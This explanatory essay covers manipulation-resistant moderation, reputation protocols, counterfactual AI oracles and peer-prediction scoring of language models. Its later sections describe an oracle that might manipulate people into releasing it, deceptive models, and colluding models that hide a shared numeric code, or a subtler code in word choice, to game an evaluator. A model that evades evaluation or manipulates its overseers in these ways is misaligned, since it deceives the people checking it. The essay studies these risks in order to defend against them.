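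*Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Paul Christiano, 2016) proposes that a trusted moderator judge a limited number of comments. A machine-learning model then uses her decisions and the users' votes to predict what she would decide about the rest. The model can learn whose votes are informative. Someone whose downvotes always match the moderator's removals gets a lot of weight, and so does someone who reliably votes against her decisions.

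The moderator's decisions are a fair test of the model only if she judges a random sample. Christiano's note *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a suitable procedure, in which the system decides each case before a random subset is chosen for people to label. In the examples below, the moderator checks a random 10% of comments in this way.

### When a lie is worth the risk

Suppose a user can get a rival's comment hidden by voting dishonestly, and this is worth g to her. If the moderator checks the comment, she restores it, and the liar loses L, which could be a deposit, an account or future earnings. With check probability q, lying pays when

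(1 − q) × g > q × L

With q = 0.1 and L = $500, the right-hand side is $50, so any lie that would earn more than about $56 is worth the risk.

This condition applies to a single lie. If someone lies about seven comments, the moderator has a 52% chance of catching at least one, so random checks work much better against habitual liars than against someone who needs to lie only once.

A good record doesn't help much with the second kind of person. Suppose a user votes honestly on 999 comments and lies about one, and the moderator checks 100 of the 1,000 at random. The user's record will be perfect 90% of the time. Even with 28 lies, it would be perfect about 5% of the time.

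A larger sample would not solve the problem, because the record mostly covers comments the user had no reason to lie about. Economists have long known that people can benefit from building a reputation for being a type of person they aren't, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes in its survey of the field. A good record also makes the eventual lie more valuable to the user, because the model gives more weight to votes from users who have usually been right.

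An attacker can even manufacture the record. Suppose he opens ten accounts and posts 500 pieces of obvious spam. The same five accounts vote for every post, and the other five vote against. The moderator checks about 50 of the posts and removes them all, so the model learns to predict removal from this voting pattern. The attacker then uses the same pattern on comments he wants hidden. When the moderator first checks one of these comments and decides to keep it, the pattern has still been right 50 times out of 51. If the model simply follows that record and the moderator keeps checking about one comment in ten, the attacker can target roughly 500 comments before the record falls to one half.

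Algorithms that learn whom to trust are usually designed to keep the average error low. These accounts look useful by that measure because they correctly identified hundreds of spam posts that the attacker wrote himself.

### More checks, larger bonds and slower reputations

The organiser can deter a lie by raising either q or L. The table shows how far she would have to raise one if the other stayed the same.

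| Gain from the lie | Check probability needed if L = $500 | Loss needed if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 9% | $450 |
| $500 | 50% | $4,500 |
| $5,000 | 91% | $45,000 |
| $50,000 | 99% | $450,000 |

**Raising q with the stakes** is practical if only a few decisions matter a great deal. For the last two rows, the moderator might as well decide every case herself. But the organiser has to recognise the important cases, and she may not know what a liar stands to gain. Checks that depend on predictions give predictors a reason to misreport, so she should either base q on the comment's importance instead of the votes it receives, or weight the rewards.

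*Venire* (2024) uses a machine-learning model to pick out cases on which moderators are likely to disagree, so that a panel can review them. This uses moderators' time well when the disagreements are honest. If such a model relied on users' votes, however, colluding accounts could keep a case from the panel by making it look uncontroversial.

**Bonds** are deposits that participants forfeit when a check goes against them. At a 10% check probability, the bond has to be nine times the gain from lying. Honest participants need the money up front, and they lose it if the moderator wrongly rules against them. If she makes that mistake in 2% of her checks on honest votes, a $4,500 bond costs an honest user an average of $9 per vote. Bonds are even harder to use when participants report probabilities. An honest forecaster who gives events a 10% chance will see one in ten of them happen, so a single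 bad forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster lied.

**Slow-earned reputation** works like a bond that people build up through time and effort. A liar who is caught loses the future income from her account, minus the cost of the work. The careful predictor in the first section earned $3,400 a month for $200 worth of reading, so losing her place would cost her $3,200 a month. If she expected to stay for another year, a 10% chance of being checked would deter her from any lie worth less than about $4,300. Under a formula that only just covers her costs, she would lose nothing by being banned. The cheapest ways to pay for effort therefore give people the least reason to protect their accounts. Even a generous income doesn't deter someone who is about to leave anyway.

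The threat of losing a bond or a reputation doesn't deter someone who can escape the loss. If a banned user can open a new account for $5 and carry on as before, L is $5, and any lie worth more than 56 cents is profitable. A waiting period before new accounts can earn anything or influence decisions raises L, though an attacker can prepare spare accounts in advance.

Colluding users can also lie through a disposable account to protect the records of their good accounts. The organiser can make this harder by requiring many votes before the site hides a comment. If a group needs 20 accounts with $50 deposits to hide a comment, it loses $1,000 from a single check, which deters lies worth up to $111.

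### Arguments aimed at the judge

The deterrence condition assumes that a check exposes the lie. But a liar who can post arguments may persuade the moderator that the false answer is right. If this works half the time, the effective check probability falls from 10% to 5%. With L still at $500, lying is then profitable when the gain exceeds $26, rather than $56.

When predictors are paid for accuracy, persuasion does further damage. A liar who has persuaded the judge earns the reward for a correct prediction, while predictors who gave the right answer lose money. Other predictors then have a reason to forecast which arguments will persuade her. This won't show up in the statistics, because the predictions will match the verdicts.

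The organiser could ban arguments, but then the judge would also lose useful evidence. Removing only the opinions, as in the Foretold trial, still lets predictors select the evidence. A better safeguard would be a second judge who examines some of the checked items without seeing any of the predictors' material. If her verdicts often differ from the first judge's on items where someone had a stake, the arguments are probably misleading. Letting opponents reply would also help, if they have enough reason to write a reply.

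### What honest users can guarantee without a judge

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies communities with no trusted moderator, where most members may be hostile. It came two years before Christiano's moderation proposal.

His main example is a community whose members can do one another favours. In each round, two members, say Alice and Bob, are picked at random. Alice can give up 1 to help Bob, who then gains either nothing or a larger amount ρ, and more than 1 on average. If Bob says he gained nothing, the other members can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice didn't help, or he is lying.

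The general model works the same way. When two users meet, they deal with each other only if both agree. Each then sees only their own payoff, which lies between −ρ and ρ. Honest users follow a common protocol and report their payoffs truthfully, while the others can do anything, including coordinate.

The protocol keeps a table of the probabilities with which each pair of users should deal with each other. Everyone starts fully trusted. After each deal, a learning algorithm uses the reported payoffs to raise some of these probabilities and lower others. If one side gains more than the other, the two can even out the difference with real payments. Without such payments, the protocol can use an internal currency to track who owes whom, but only if honest users can expect to gain equally from their deals with one another.

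The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some group of honest users did much worse than if they had dealt only with one another. Then a fixed rule of raising the probabilities inside the group and lowering those between the group and outsiders would have improved the results a lot. But the learning algorithm guarantees that no fixed rule of this kind could have improved the results by much. The algorithm doesn't require information about who belongs to the group, so the guarantee covers every honest group at once, including groups with incompatible tastes.

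For N users and T rounds, the honest group's expected total payoff is at least

what they would get by dealing only with one another − C × ρ × ∛(N × T²)

where C is a constant. If there are k rounds per user, each hostile user costs the honest group at most about ρ × k^(2/3) in total, up to a constant. Eight times as many rounds therefore raise the possible loss fourfold, which halves the average loss per round. Christiano also proves that every protocol must sometimes lose about ρ × √k per hostile user, because it takes that much bad experience to identify one statistically.

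The bound per honest user doesn't depend on the size of the community, but it depends heavily on the share of users who are honest, α. Suppose a favour uses 1 unit of value and is equally likely to produce 4 units or none. An honest user could gain α × k by dealing only with other honest users, but the bound allows a loss of up to 4 × k^(2/3) / α if C is 1. A gain is therefore guaranteed only when k is above (4/α²)³.

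| Share of honest users | Rounds per user before the guarantee promises a gain |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 120 |
| 50% | about 4,100 |
| 10% | 64 million |

An honest minority is therefore safe in theory, but may have to wait a very long time. Christiano estimates that, with plausible figures, users would need tens of thousands of interactions, though better bounds might reduce this to hundreds. He adds that the protocol may do better in practice than in the worst case.

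The guarantee also leaves out some of the dangers discussed above, such as the user with a good record who lies once, when it matters. The allowed loss is proportional to ρ, the largest possible payoff, so if one such lie can do a thousand times the usual damage, the bound is a thousand times weaker.

The protocol also assumes that the system can verify identities. Since each hostile user can do some damage, an attacker with many accounts can do a great deal. Christiano suggests requiring a deposit large enough to cover the harm a new user could cause. The system might refund the deposit after the interaction went well, so attackers could recover their money only by becoming useful members.

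Finally, the protocol relies on users to report their gains honestly but doesn't reward them for it. A user who slightly understates her gains pays less to others, and people will still want to deal with her if she doesn't overdo it. Christiano points out that, in general, no protocol can achieve the full guarantee and also make honest reporting an equilibrium. This follows from the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on bargaining.

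### Predictions that change their own verdict

A prediction can change the verdict even when no argument comes with it. A moderator who sees that the model predicts she will remove a comment may be more inclined to remove it, much as Deep Funding's maintainers probably left many of the AI's suggested weights in place. A predictor paid for accuracy then gains by choosing the answer that people will adopt after reading it.

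*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls such answers self-fulfilling prophecies. It points out that people who ask about future risks want the opposite, a warning that leads someone to prevent the harm, even though this makes the prediction wrong.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a solution called the *counterfactual oracle*, where an *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is extremely intelligent and at least one possible answer would manipulate people into releasing it.

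1. The oracle gives an answer, and a random draw decides whether people may read it.
2. Usually they may. The oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.
3. Occasionally the draw produces an *erasure*. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

If E stands for an erasure, F for the quantity in question and o for the oracle's answer, then

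reward = S(F, o) if E happens, and 0 otherwise

The oracle maximizes its expected reward by reporting the average value of F given E, which is what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers can't increase the reward, because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which what happens after people read an answer has no effect on the reward.

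This is a spot-check with the added condition that nobody may see the checked predictions before the verdict. Samantha's organiser could easily do this by collecting the forecasts, drawing ten papers, keeping the forecasts on those ten secret until Samantha had finished, and publishing the forecasts on the other 90 immediately. Keeping the predictors' arguments about the ten papers secret as well would remove the reward for persuading Samantha, but she would also lose their help.

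Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the oracle's forecast, the companies earn fixed profits of 0 to 25. If people read it, a company earns 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the profit the oracle predicted. A small neural network learned only from erasures, the cases where nobody read the forecast. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

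| For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast | Forecast | Profit once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 6 | 7.8 |
| Oracle rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The second row follows from their formula, though they didn't train such an oracle. It would be perfectly accurate because it had inflated the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle avoids this, but an investor who wants to know what the company will really earn gets the wrong number. The design best suits questions about what would happen without the oracle's influence.

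Other objections are practical. The oracle learns only from erasures, so with an erasure rate of 1% it takes 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 training examples. Each question must also have an answer that someone will measure after an erasure. For example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works can give a useful answer only if doctors would test the treatment even when nobody has read the oracle's prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the AI's planning model, so people wouldn't have to give up any real answers. But the oracle's answers then depend on how accurate that model is.

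When an important answer is erased, people will want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle could predict that people would read a second oracle's answer, so its forecast would include the second oracle's influence. Two organisations with separate oracles have the same problem if they ask about the same event. If each erases 1% of its answers independently, then when one answer is hidden, people still read the other 99% of the time. Using the same random draw for both oracles would fix this, but the organisations would have to coordinate.

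The discussion around *Problems with counterfactual oracles* addresses the worry that an oracle might learn to manipulate its users. The reply is that the oracle learns only in episodes where a secure automatic system reads the output, and not in those where people use it. This removes the reward for manipulation as long as nobody can tamper with the scoring system and the oracle optimizes only its current reward. An oracle that also optimized later rewards might use a published answer to get easier questions in future, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require each task to be a separate episode.

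Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* argues that Christiano's counterfactual oversight is the same idea applied to imitating people. The title also fairly describes virtual moderation with random checks, provided the moderator doesn't see the model's predictions before she decides.

### Ranking language models without an answer key

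A moderator or other judge may also be too weak to recognise a good lie. Peer prediction avoids the problem because it needs no judge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, test whether it can distinguish honest language models from deceptive ones.

Several models answer the same question. A separate and often much smaller model, called the expert, estimates how likely participant B was to give the answer it gave. The expert then sees participant A's answer and makes a new estimate. A's score is the improvement:

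score of A = log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

The scheme adds up these scores over all the other participants and experts. In the paper's worked example, the log-probability of one answer fell from −309.0 to −325.4 after the expert saw another participant's answer. Because this second answer was misleading, the participant who gave it lost 16.4 points.

Qiu and colleagues used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters, mostly from 2024, and 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They used the correct answers only to evaluate the method, not to compute the scores.

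| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Three sizes of the Llama 3.1 model | Larger models tended to score higher |
| Correlation between a model's score and its accuracy, by subject | 0.50 overall, 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, −0.56 in general knowledge |
| Two copies of a model, one told to deceive | The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models |
| Retraining a model that had learned to deceive | Accuracy rose from 34% to 43%, compared with 51% before the deceptive training |

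Peer prediction let weak experts evaluate much stronger participants, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. By contrast, a language model asked to grade the answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the participants' answers, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions and lowers the liar's score more.

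The advantage disappears with stronger experts. In a test of whether scores identified correct individual answers, peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues say that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are bound to be low, but this doesn't explain a negative one. Direct grading looks better than peer prediction when a competent judge is available.

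The method can also fail when many participants are deceptive. With four copies of Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better than the honest ones. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

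Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. A second theorem extends an approximate version of this result to participants with different beliefs, if there are enough participants and experts. The theorems don't cover collusion, which the researchers call a challenging problem for future work. They also assume that each participant's report depends only on its own private answer to the question.

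Colluding models could break that assumption, as Ana and Ben did when they graded essays by neatness. Suppose two models compute the same 20-digit number from the wording of the question and add it to their answers. The expert can't guess the number in advance but can copy it from the first answer when predicting the second. This could earn each model about 46 points, compared with a highest score of 14.8 between two different participants in the worked example. A person would notice the number at once but might miss a subtler code hidden in the choice of words.

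Honest models can also share the same mistake, and the score would then reward them for agreeing on it.

Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so even this method needs a few checks. A dishonest model could answer those questions honestly and lie on later ones. The test set should therefore include questions where a model could gain by lying.
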